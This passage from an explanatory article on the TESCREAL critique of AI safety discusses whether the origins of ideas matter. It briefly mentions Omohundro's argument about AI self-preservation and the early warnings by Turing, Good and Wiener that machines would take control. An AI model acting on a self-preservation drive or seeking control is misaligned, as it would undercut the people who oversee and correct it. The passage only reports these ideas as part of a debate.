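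The origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and scientists who reject his politics still use it. Critics can look for flaws in Omohundro's argument about self-preservation by examining its reasoning. Origins matter more when people must decide whom to trust, or when they suspect that a group has overlooked something, such as the workers who label its data.

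The fear of machines predates the modern form of the movements in the TESCREAL bundle. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that machines would take control, and I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion before the first cryonics society existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that "the dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable. These examples show that transhumanists did not invent the worry, but they leave much of the TESCREAL thesis intact. Turing, Wiener and Good founded no AI companies, and Gebru and Torres are mainly asking who turned AGI into a goal and paid for it.
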